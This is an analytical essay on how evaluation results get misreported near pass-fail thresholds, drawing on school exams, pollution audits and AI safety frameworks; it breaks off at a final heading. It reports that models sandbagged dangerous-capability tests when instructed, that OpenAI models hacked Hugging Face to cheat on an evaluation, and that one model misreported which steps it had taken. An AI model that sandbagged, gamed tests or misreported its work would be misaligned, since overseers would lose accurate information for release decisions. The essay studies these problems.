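# Misreporting of evaluation results when release decisions depend on passing a threshold

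## What misreporting at a pass-fail threshold means

A teacher in New York gives a student's history exam a 64, one point below the state's passing score of 65. After a colleague rereads one essay, the score goes up to 65, and the student has the last pass she needs for her diploma.

The pupil is imaginary, but *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, reports changes of this kind in every subject of the Regents examinations, New York's high-school exit exams. The same arrangement exists wherever a decision depends on one number. A factory keeps its permit if its emissions stay under a limit. A company releases an AI model if the model scores low enough on a test of its ability to help someone build a weapon. The threshold, or cutoff, is the value that separates a pass from a fail. The release decision is the act that depends on the result, such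 as granting the diploma, certifying the factory or making the model available. A false pass is a reported pass that an honest, complete test would not have given.

Misreporting means altering, selecting, re-running or redefining results so that the report misleads readers about what the test found, whether or not anyone intended it. A threshold gives people a particular reason to do this. On the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100, one more point may get a pupil with 64 a diploma but gets a pupil with 40 nothing. A change from 64 to 65 is also among the hardest to notice, because two fair-minded markers can easily differ by a point.

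### Four forms

Altering means changing a number after the test has produced it. Examples are the teacher's 65 and an auditor who reads 190 on the instrument at a factory chimney but writes 140 in the report because the legal limit is 150. If anyone kept the raw record, the report will disagree with it.

Selection means leaving out some results without altering the rest. A factory might sample its chimney on five days and submit only the cleanest sample. A developer might run its model on ten benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with scored answers) and publish only the six on which it beat its rivals. Selection can also happen before the test. Dee and colleagues cite evidence that some schools tried to influence which pupils sat the exam once test results began to count against them.

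Re-running means repeating the test until one result passes and then reporting only that result. A model that should fail can pass this way by chance. If it has a one-in-five chance of passing any single run, its chance of passing at least once in five runs is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule in a simulation of the AI market. In each round, the program draws a noisy new score for every company's model and publishes either that score or the last published one, whichever is higher. A model's published score can therefore rise even if the model never improves, and it can never fall. The rule is meant to imitate how companies report in public, but it is an assumption, not evidence against any company. Repetition is harmless when the report discloses it. For example, New York offers the Regents exams in January,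 June and August, and a pupil who fails one sitting and passes a later one misleads nobody if the record shows both results.

Redefining changes what counts as a pass. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves five or more of ten dangerous tasks, and its new model solves six. The developer could raise the threshold to seven, or declare two of the solved tasks badly designed and report a score of four. Either step might be justified, and institutions do change thresholds openly. New York raised the scores required for its lowest diploma for one entering class after another, then abolished that diploma for most pupils. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the changes to the company's rules, new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Readers can judge a change if they can see both the old threshold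 and the new one. Redefinition becomes misreporting when the report presents the new threshold as if it had always applied.

### What falls outside the term

People most often confuse misreporting with honest measurement error. Every score has a standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one that results from chance alone. A pupil whose work deserves 63 may get 65 and pass because the marker was lenient. An honest and complete test gave her that mark, so the pass is not false in the sense used here. Some pupils who deserved to pass also fail by chance, whereas misreporting at a threshold mostly turns fails into passes.

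Narrow preparation is a different problem. Dee and colleagues point to earlier research in which teachers under pressure from tests taught only the tested content and concentrated on pupils near the cutoff. The resulting scores are real, and pupils would get much the same marks if they sat the exam again the next day. But the scores are weaker evidence that a pupil knows history, which is what people take them to show. Reporting scores as achievement becomes misreporting once preparation includes the actual questions, because the test measures achievement only if the questions are new to the pupil. In an American experiment in Texarkana around 1970, private contractors who were paid according to pupils' gains on a test taught them the answers to items that were going to be on it. AI researchers call the equivalent problem contamination, where benchmark questions and answers end up in a model's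 training data.

An AI model can also distort a result itself, by cheating to raise its score or holding back to lower it. *AI Sandbagging*, by van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The researchers told GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, leading models at the time, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular capabilities unless given a password, and the models also hid knowledge on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge not used in the training. Because the researchers instructed the models to underperform, the experiment shows that models can do so selectively, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

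Responsibility depends on what the developer did and knew. A developer that trains its model to score low unless given a password, and then reports the low score, has misreported. If the model itself lowered the score and the developer tested in good faith, the developer has not misreported, although the pass is still false. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously enough to list, among the limitations of its risk assessment, that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

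### Why intent is hard to prove

A mark sheet records a score but not the marker's reason for choosing it. Two teachers rate each Regents essay from one to four, and if their ratings are one step apart, the pupil gets the average. A marker who raises a borderline essay by one step therefore stays within the range of honest disagreement, and that step may be enough to bring the whole exam up to the pass mark. Dee and colleagues conclude from the overall pattern of scores that teachers raised scores on purpose. Their data do not identify who graded which exam, so the pattern cannot be used to show that any particular teacher did so.

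Reports can also mislead when everyone involved has followed the rules. Until 2011, the guidelines for Regents mathematics and science exams tried to improve accuracy by telling schools to rescore any paper that first scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers rating the written answers. This is one-sided re-checking, because only results on the unwanted side of the threshold are checked again. For example, a paper that deserves to fail might have a 20 percent chance of passing each time it is marked. If only failing papers are marked again, and the second mark stands, its chance of passing rises to 36 percent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). Papers that passed by mistake are not marked again, so those mistakes are not corrected. Dee and colleagues also found manipulation in history exams, which the rule did not cover, so the rule cannot explain all of it, though they think it may have shaped how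 schools approached marking in general.

A team testing an AI model will naturally search the test for bugs after an alarming score. It has much less reason to search after a reassuring one, so the published report may include a score that a bug produced. For someone deciding whether to believe a pass, it is therefore useful to know what the team did to the results and whether the report discloses it. The team's intent matters more for deciding on a punishment.

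### Passing high and passing low

Passing can require a high score, as it does for a pupil or for a model on a coding benchmark, or a low score, as it does for a factory or for an AI model in a danger test (an evaluation of whether the model can do something harmful).

A model passes a danger test by scoring low, so testers can produce a false pass by doing too little. In a school, a false pass usually requires someone to tamper with a score. A pupil with a broken calculator gets a worse mark and has every reason to complain, but a model with a broken tool in a danger test gets a worse mark that counts as a pass. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model can break into a well-defended computer network. The testers give the model one attempt and no specialist software, and it fails. It might succeed with twenty attempts, good tools and some extra training. A report of the single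 attempt could be entirely accurate and still give little information about what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

Elicitation is the use of tools, prompts, repeated attempts and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) to bring out the most a model can do in testing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' published rules by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists full elicitation as one of those elements, describing it as an intention to evaluate models in a way that does not underestimate them. It is hard to check from a score alone whether a developer has followed through, because a weak model and a weak test can produce the same low score.

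One model may need high scores to satisfy customers and low scores on dangerous tasks to pass the safety review. The selective underperformance in the sandbagging experiment matters because ordinary benchmarks would reveal a general drop in ability but not a drop confined to dangerous tasks.

### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law is one of two sayings that come up in almost every discussion of this subject and that people often conflate. The American social scientist Donald Campbell proposed it in the 1970s when writing about the evaluation of public programmes. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. The Texarkana contractors were among his examples.

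Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for whichever measure of the money supply had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most sharply for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. That year the British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Her wording is stronger than Goodhart's, which described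 only a tendency.

Campbell's law gives a reason to expect more distortion in an exam that decides a diploma than in one that decides nothing. Predicting where on the scale the distortion will appear requires a further premise, that the stakes jump at a particular point, as they do at a threshold. The law is also not a law in the strict sense. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he thought the American cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to distortion, even though governments used it for decisions.

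Goodhart's law concerns a relationship, such as the one between exam marks and knowledge of history, and that relationship can fail even when every result is recorded accurately. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, companies learn that spending on what the benchmarks reward raises scores faster than spending on what customers need. Scores then drift away from customers' satisfaction, although no company sets out to cheat. The researchers acknowledge that their design partly builds this result in, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but cannot measure its size. Neither law is evidence that a given school, auditor or developer has misreported anything.

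The popular version of Goodhart's law leaves out his point that the authorities who set a target often want to show that it has been met. They may ignore manipulation so that they can claim a success. Outsiders therefore cannot assume that whoever receives a false pass wants to find out that it is false.

### Who measures, who reports and who decides

Three jobs stand between a test and its consequences, and schools, auditing and AI development hand them out differently.

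| | Who measures | Who reports | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regents exams before central marking | Teachers at the pupil's own school | The school, to its district and the state | The state, through its rule on scores |
| Pollution audit that the factory pays for | An auditor whom the factory hires | The auditor | The regulator |
| Danger test of an AI model | The developer, sometimes with an outside evaluator | The developer | The developer's leadership |

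In New York, high schools marked the Regents exams themselves, and state and city ratings of the schools drew on the results. But the state set the passing score, and teachers could not lower it. In auditing, an outsider does the measuring but may depend on the client for income. In the Indian state of Gujarat, for example, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Similarly, a company's managers prepare its accounts, an auditor paid by the company gives an opinion on them, and investors and lenders decide what to do with their money.

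An AI developer can hold all three jobs and also write the threshold. It does this in its safety framework, a set of published rules that tie capability thresholds to safeguards and release decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one by then. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A group of internal safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI has been rewriting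 the framework since the summer of 2026.

A developer that tests its own models, reports the results and decides whether to release them may still find that they are not safe. OpenAI did all three for its model Astra. In September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that release would require stronger safeguards.

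Outsiders learn about such decisions largely from the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model, including its test results. Outside evaluators also test models themselves or review a developer's tests, though Dave and colleagues note that they may have a conflict of interest when the companies they evaluate also pay them. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols, but the providers still run the evaluations. According to Dave and colleagues, regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to work from published results, audits, incident reports and the press.

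## Working out who gains from a false pass

A reader who cannot repeat a test can still work out whether the people reporting it stood to gain by misreporting. The calculation needs four quantities. V is what a false pass is worth to the person who reports it, compared with reporting an honest fail, and that person keeps V only if nobody detects the misreporting. The probability of detection is p, the penalty after detection is L, and the cost of producing the false pass is c. Misreporting pays on average when

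(1 − p)V − pL − c > 0

The gain counts only to the extent that the person is likely to keep it, the penalty only to the extent that the person is likely to pay it, and c comes off in either case. Solving for p gives

p < (V − c)/(V + L)

The right-hand side is a break-even point. If detection is less likely than that, misreporting pays. If it is more likely, honesty pays better.

The break-even point can vary widely, as two invented cases show. In both, faking costs nothing, so c = 0. An auditor who could earn 10 from a false pass, and would lose a licence worth 90 if caught, has a break-even point of 10/(10 + 90), or 10 percent. An inspector who catches slightly more than one false report in ten will deter him. A company that could earn 100 and would pay a fine of 1 has a break-even point of 100/(100 + 1), or about 99 percent, and hardly any inspector could catch that many false reports.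 Raising the company's fine to 100 would lower its break-even point to 50 percent.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, use these payoffs to model two AI agents, one that proposes trades and one that audits some of the proposals. (The final condition printed in their article reverses the signs of the cost terms. The version above follows from their two payoff equations.) Their p is the chance that an audit takes place multiplied by the chance that it exposes the fake, so an inspector who reads one report in five and spots half of the fakes among them has a p of 10 percent. They also ran a simulation with agents built on the language model GPT-4.1. When the proposing agent had to attach checkable claims, few bad trades got through at any level of auditing they tried. This supports their design, but the results varied too little to test the inequality well, and they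 are not evidence about how companies behave.

Deterrence is harder for AI releases than the basic formula suggests, partly because c, the cost of cheating, can be negative. Faking an exam score or a pollution reading usually takes extra work, so c is positive, but a weak danger test costs less to run than a thorough one. If the company with V = 100 and L = 1 also saves 2 by skimping on elicitation, its break-even probability of detection is 102/101. Because this is above 1, the company would gain by presenting the weak test as a thorough one even if detection were certain.

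The formula also assumes that detection takes away the whole gain. But a company that sells a model for six months before anyone finds the problem has already collected that revenue. Suppose V is 100 and L is 60. If detection wipes out the gain, the break-even point is 100/160, or 62.5 percent. If the company keeps half the gain, it rises to 100/110, or about 91 percent.

Nobody outside an organisation knows these numbers exactly, and people inside it act on their own guess at p, which may be wrong. Many people also dislike lying so much that no realistic gain would persuade them to do it. Their c is larger than V, so they stay honest even when they are sure that nobody will check. The inequality can therefore help decide which results to check, but it cannot identify who has misreported.

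### Why the temptation is strongest near the cutoff

A marker gains from raising a score only if it reaches the pass mark, while the effort and the risk of detection grow with each point added. Suppose the pass mark is 65, a pass is worth 10 to the marker, and the penalty if detected is 10. Each added point takes effort that the marker counts as a loss of 1, and raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points. Raising a 64 to the pass mark is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7. Raising a 63 is worth 4, and raising a 62 is worth 1. Raising a 61 would lose the marker 2, so a marker who follows the calculation would not change it.

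A score far below a danger threshold is less reassuring than a school mark far above 65, because one decision can change a danger-test score by a lot. Withholding software tools from a model might reduce the number of dangerous tasks it completes from nine to two. That would take no more effort than reducing it from five to four, and would leave no more evidence.

Schools can respond to the same incentive without breaking any rule. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, studied Chicago's public schools after two reforms, one introduced by the school district in 1996 and the other the federal No Child Left Behind Act of 2002. Both held schools accountable for how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. After each reform, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range, but not among the lowest achievers.

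A count of proficient pupils gives a school a reason to produce that pattern. The count rises by one when the school helps a pupil across the line, but not when a weak pupil makes equal progress and still falls short. Extra teaching carries no risk of detection and no penalty, so it is worthwhile for the school whenever the gain exceeds the effort. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that the required standard also differed between grades and years, so the kind of pupil closest to it varied.

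This did not require any misreporting, though the weakest pupils did not share in the gains. An AI developer can also lawfully remove hazardous material from the training data until the model really does fall below a danger threshold. A strong incentive and a result that barely passes are therefore not enough to establish misreporting.

### What teachers, auditors and developers stand to gain

When a teacher changes a failing 64 to a passing 65, the pupil is the one who gets the diploma. The teacher may act out of sympathy for a pupil she has taught all year, or because she fears sanctions against a school with too many fails. Her motive matters for prevention, because lifting the sanctions would remove the fear but not the sympathy.

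The pupil gains too, at least at first. Employers and colleges that rely on the diploma each bear a little of the harm, as do graduates who earned theirs. The pupil may also be harmed if failing would have brought her extra teaching. None of these people is likely to notice one false pass, so complaints do little to raise p.

An auditor mainly wants to keep the client. The fee is usually much smaller than what the client gains from a clean report, which may spare a factory the cost of new filters or even the loss of its permit, so the client can easily afford to reward leniency by renewing the contract. But an auditor with many clients has a lot to lose, since exposure over one of them may drive away the rest. When a pollution audit is wrong, people who live near the factory breathe the pollution, and when a company's accounts are wrong, investors and lenders lose money.

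For an AI developer, V includes the revenue from a release, the customers who might otherwise go to a rival, and the value of keeping to a launch date. People within the company share these gains unevenly. A manager whose standing depends on an October launch may gain a lot from a pass, while the company as a whole would pay any later fine. The engineers who run the tests may gain little. Treating the developer as a single actor can hide the different incentives of the person who sets the schedule and the person who reads the results.

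If a dangerous model passes, customers bear part of the harm, but much of it can fall on people who never used the model. OpenAI apologised in September 2026 for hacking Australian government websites in June. Mother Jones reported that it had gained access to non-public data and added files to a server. No one has traced that intrusion to a false pass, but it gives an idea of who would suffer from one. The inequality has no term for harm to outsiders, so even very serious harm will not deter a calculating developer unless a court, a regulator or the market makes some of it part of L.

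Outsiders are also unlikely to detect a developer's false pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, notes that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Even when a developer lets outsiders examine non-public information, it can influence the timing and scope of their assessment and whether the assessment is published.

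### Reports of hurried testing

In 2026, some employees talked to reporters about things outsiders could not see. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that they were worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures. Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

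The employees also told The New York Times that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that the company had dismissed those concerns or acted too slowly. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the security firm Abundant Security, thought OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very fast and focused on beating its competitors. Saxe is an outsider, but his opinion fits the employees' account of the company's priorities.

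OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was committed to safety, took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development.

The account has better support than a rumour, because the reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns. The reporters rely on the employees' word for the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The employees were not authorised to speak and the article does not name them, so a reader cannot judge how much of the testing they saw or whether they had a grievance. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.

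The complaint was about monitoring and security. Nobody in the article accuses OpenAI of changing a score or hiding a failed test. The link to false passes is indirect, because testers in a hurry are more likely to miss a dangerous capability.

Poor monitoring can also let through a score that overstates a model's ability. OpenAI has acknowledged that two of its models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A developer that was not watching closely could have reported the stolen result as real ability without intending to mislead. The employees' account is therefore a reason to doubt results from that period and good evidence that release dates affected how OpenAI tested, but it is not evidence that OpenAI reported a false pass.

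In November, the news site Axios published a broader account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Employees with direct knowledge of the matter said they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This fear is about future decisions, so it does not corroborate the two OpenAI employees' report that testing was cut short to meet a date.

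An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. IBTimes UK observed that the Axios article names none of the employees and includes no executive's answer to the specific charge about profits. Anthropic's statement comes close to answering that charge, but it is a promise that readers can check only when holding back becomes expensive.

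More than two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than two, but people who think their employer is taking too much risk have more reason to call a reporter than contented colleagues do. The number who spoke is therefore weak evidence of how common the view is.

### When developers announce unwelcome results

AI developers have also announced results they presumably didn't want. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of safeguards against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity, and in September it declared that Astra had reached Critical. At the end of that month, it shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

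Under the incentive account, a self-interested developer will hide bad news when the gain is large and detection is unlikely. These cases don't refute that account, because it doesn't imply that developers always hide bad news. A counterexample would be an admission that seriously harmed the developer and that it could easily have avoided making.

The ASL-3 and High announcements do not meet that description. Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the relevant threshold but had not established that it had. OpenAI also presented the High designation as a precaution. Both companies still released the models. V, the difference between a false pass and an honest fail, shrinks when an honest fail still leads to a release.

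Suppose a release is worth 100, the required safeguards cost 5, and the penalty for misreporting is 20. If a fail blocks the release, V is 100 and the break-even point is 100/120, or 83 percent. If a fail only means paying for the safeguards, V is 5 and the break-even point falls to 5/25, or 20 percent. Announcing that a model might be dangerous can also help sell it, because customers learn that the model is powerful. There is no evidence that either company acted for that reason, and the safeguards were a real expense.

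The companies had little to lose by making these admissions. That is a strength of the rule, since it produces honest reports from companies that might not be honest if they had more to lose. But the admissions give little indication of what the same companies would do if a fail meant losing the release altogether.

The Astra announcement went beyond a precaution, but here too the model was released, in September and with restrictions on its use for hacking. By then the attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge, and many people would have disbelieved a claim that OpenAI's best model posed no serious cyber risk. The honest report may therefore also have been safer commercially.

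OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had and had not taken on a task, as Mother Jones reported. She also spoke of the need to stop models from taking shortcuts to an easy answer. The New York Times attributed the decision to security concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. On either account, the company's leaders gave up a launch because of a problem its own staff had found, which contradicts the theory that revenue always comes first.

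But OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. According to Mother Jones, it was reportedly investigating tens of thousands of security incidents and had just said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. Both p and L in the inequality were unusually high. The fault Jain described would also have been hard to hide, because customers who relied on the model's reports of its own work would have encountered it themselves. And a model that misreports its own work is a worse product, so in this case caution was in OpenAI's commercial interest.

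OpenAI's stated reasons may still be true. A company acting purely on principle and one that had calculated its interests could both have shelved the model that week, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision which kind of company OpenAI is. Counting such decisions would not help them tell either, because they learn about a failed test only if the developer or an employee reveals it, and they would count a hidden failure as a pass.

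Restraint would be more informative if it came before any public incident, cost the company a lot of money, and happened with nobody outside watching. Mills's sources describe something like that cost. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. If that is accurate, the companies are giving up a great deal of revenue, at least for now. This comes from the same group of unnamed people, some of whom fear that the restraint will not last.

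## Checking whether the threshold moved

Someone who stands to gain from a pass may be able to get one by moving the threshold instead of changing the score. A pass can therefore be misleading even when the score is accurate, if the threshold moved after people knew the result or could guess it.

In the summer of 2024, Oklahoma's education department published test results showing large gains. The share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen 24 percentage points since 2022, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. The department did not mention that it had lowered the scores needed for proficiency. *State's Academic Progress Stagnant* recounts that the news outlet Oklahoma Voice obtained internal documents showing that, without the change, statewide results in English and maths would have been about the same as the year before.

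A reader can check for this in four steps:

1. Find the dated version of the threshold that applied when testing began.
2. Compare it with the version that applied at release, including the definitions, the footnotes and the consequences of a fail.
3. Find out who approved any change and whether they gained from a pass.
4. Work out whether the result would have passed under the old version.

Restating the result is the most informative step, but it is often the hardest because it may require records that only the organisation holds. In Oklahoma, it required documents that the department had not released.

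### Comparing state standards on one scale

Once a state has replaced its whole test, nobody can apply the old cutoff to the new scores. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, addresses this by using a second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). NAEP tests a sample of pupils in each state and reports their scores on a common scale from 0 to 500.

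The mapping works by matching percentages. In an example from *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026), 70 percent of a state's pupils are proficient on the state test and the top 70 percent score 241 or more on NAEP, so the state's standard maps to 241. If the state lowers its cutoff so that 80 percent pass, and pupils know no more than before, the standard will map to the lower NAEP score that the top 80 percent reach.

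The most recent full edition uses results from 2022. It gives the following gaps, in NAEP points, between the most and least demanding states, counting only states with data for all three years:

| | 2013 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 reading | 76 | 38 | 49 |
| Grade 4 mathematics | 49 | 38 | 33 |
| Grade 8 reading | 65 | 52 | 49 |
| Grade 8 mathematics | 53 | 45 | 52 |

In fourth-grade reading, only 30 points separate NAEP's own Basic and Proficient levels, so a child who is proficient in one state could fall well short in another. To tell whether a state moved its threshold, statisticians have to compare the same state in different years, because these gaps between states don't show that.

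The No Child Left Behind Act gave states a reason to lower their standards. It required all pupils to be proficient by 2014 but let each state choose its own test and cutoff. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto NAEP Scales* (Bandeira de Mello, Blankenship and McLaughlin, 2009) compared state standards in 2005 and 2007. States had substantially changed 58 tests, counting each subject and grade separately. The standard fell on 26 of them, rose on 12 and showed no significant change on 20.

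Mark Schneider, who ran NCES until 2008, told Education Week (2009) that many states were "changing the bar so that a lot more students will become proficient". An official in Wyoming, where standards had fallen, gave a more innocent explanation. The official said the state's old test had a high standard but no consequences for schools that missed it, and that the state had designed the new test partly around teachers' views of what pupils should be able to do in each grade.

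The mapping cannot show which explanation is right, and a mapped standard can move even when the state has changed nothing. Bandeira de Mello and colleagues found significant shifts in 32 of the 88 cases in which states reported no substantial change to the test. Andrew Ho, an education researcher at Harvard, told Education Week that most states had not changed their cutoffs and that results were changing faster on one test than on the other. For example, if teachers concentrate on what the state test covers, more pupils will pass it while NAEP scores stay the same, and the standard will appear to fall.

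The next edition, NCES's *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (2011), also complicates Schneider's suspicion. In the 34 cases where states changed their tests between 2007 and 2009, the standard rose in 21 and fell in five. If the 2014 deadline had been driving the changes, more states should have lowered their standards as it approached. From 2005 to 2009, though, standards still fell in more cases than they rose, by 40 to 25.

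Standards later rose a good deal. In fourth-grade reading, 26 of 48 states had a standard below NAEP Basic in 2013, but only two did in 2022, when Oklahoma was one of six states with a standard at the Proficient level. Oklahoma is down to Basic in NCES's preliminary mapping for 2024, which fits the internal documents. The preliminary method is simpler than the full one, and last time the results for 11 states changed before the final version.

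### Materiality in auditing

Auditors have to decide how large an error must be to matter, a threshold they call materiality. An error is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, but in practice auditors usually start with a percentage.

Auditors commonly set materiality, the limit on uncorrected errors, at 5 percent of profit or 1 percent of sales as a rule of thumb. Suppose a company reports a profit of £10 million on sales of £80 million, and the auditor finds that the profit is overstated by £600,000. Under the first rule, the limit is £500,000, and the company must correct the error or accept a public warning in the audit report. Under the second, the limit is £800,000, and the accounts can pass uncorrected.

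Auditors set materiality when they plan the audit, before they know what errors they will find, and they can revise it as they learn more. If profit turns out to be half the forecast, a limit based on the forecast is too high and the auditor should lower it. Basing the limit on sales instead of profit after the £600,000 error had turned up would be much harder to defend. The auditor should record such a change in the working papers, but investors do not see those. Audit reports on listed British companies give the materiality figure, so investors can at least compare it with the previous year's, but American reports generally leave it out.

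An error below the limit can still change whether a company appears to meet some other threshold. If the terms of the company's bank loan require a profit of at least £9.8 million, an overstatement of £300,000 would hide a breach, even though it is smaller than either limit. Partly because of cases like this, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned in 1999 against judging materiality by percentages alone.

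### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic publishes dated versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can do most of the comparison of old and new thresholds themselves. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission, and no regulator has to agree.

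On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the tier of safeguards it was about to apply to the model as a precaution. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people Anthropic had to guard against. The new version excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders", according to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). On its website, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision to a footnote.

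Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said these people were more likely to bypass a model's safeguards than to steal the model, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to the risk. The argument is reasonable, but it apparently would have been just as good a year earlier, so it does not explain the timing.

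The changelog also omits whether Anthropic's security would have met the older wording, so readers cannot tell from it whether Anthropic met its own standard for the release only because the wording had changed. Outsiders cannot judge how much the change weakened the standard, because they do not know how many employees had enough access to count as sophisticated insiders.

Checking dates can also help a developer's case. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but that the policy in force when it released Claude Opus 4 did not publicly define ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and referred to an October 2024 revision. The March 2025 changelog entry is more explicit, recording that Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the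 next level's evaluations in advance and added or clarified the capability thresholds that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic had therefore withdrawn the promise openly, though less than two months before the release.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) changed what happens when a model fails. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 instead sets out recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither promise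 applies if even one competitor with weak safety measures is close behind. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it made clear in a later version.

Anthropic's reason was that if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. The forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives its writer's views rather than Anthropic's, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The original promise was therefore weaker than many readers had assumed, but still stronger than its replacement.

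The same rewrite removed a threshold that Anthropic was finding it hard to show its models had not crossed. Under the previous version, if a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 had no threshold for entry-level research, only one for a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. Removing the old threshold saved the company little work, though the timing looks convenient. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered similar ground, and version 3.0 had a separate threshold for models in a position to commit serious sabotage.

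In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February wording covered a model that could "significantly help" threat actors obtain weapons capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts in developing weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model that gives a weapons team a lot of help without replacing the expert could therefore cross the February threshold but not the May one. The May threshold is stricter about severity, because it includes weapons about as harmful as COVID-19. Someone who reads that a newer model is below the threshold needs to know what kind of help the testers found.

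### OpenAI's clause about rivals

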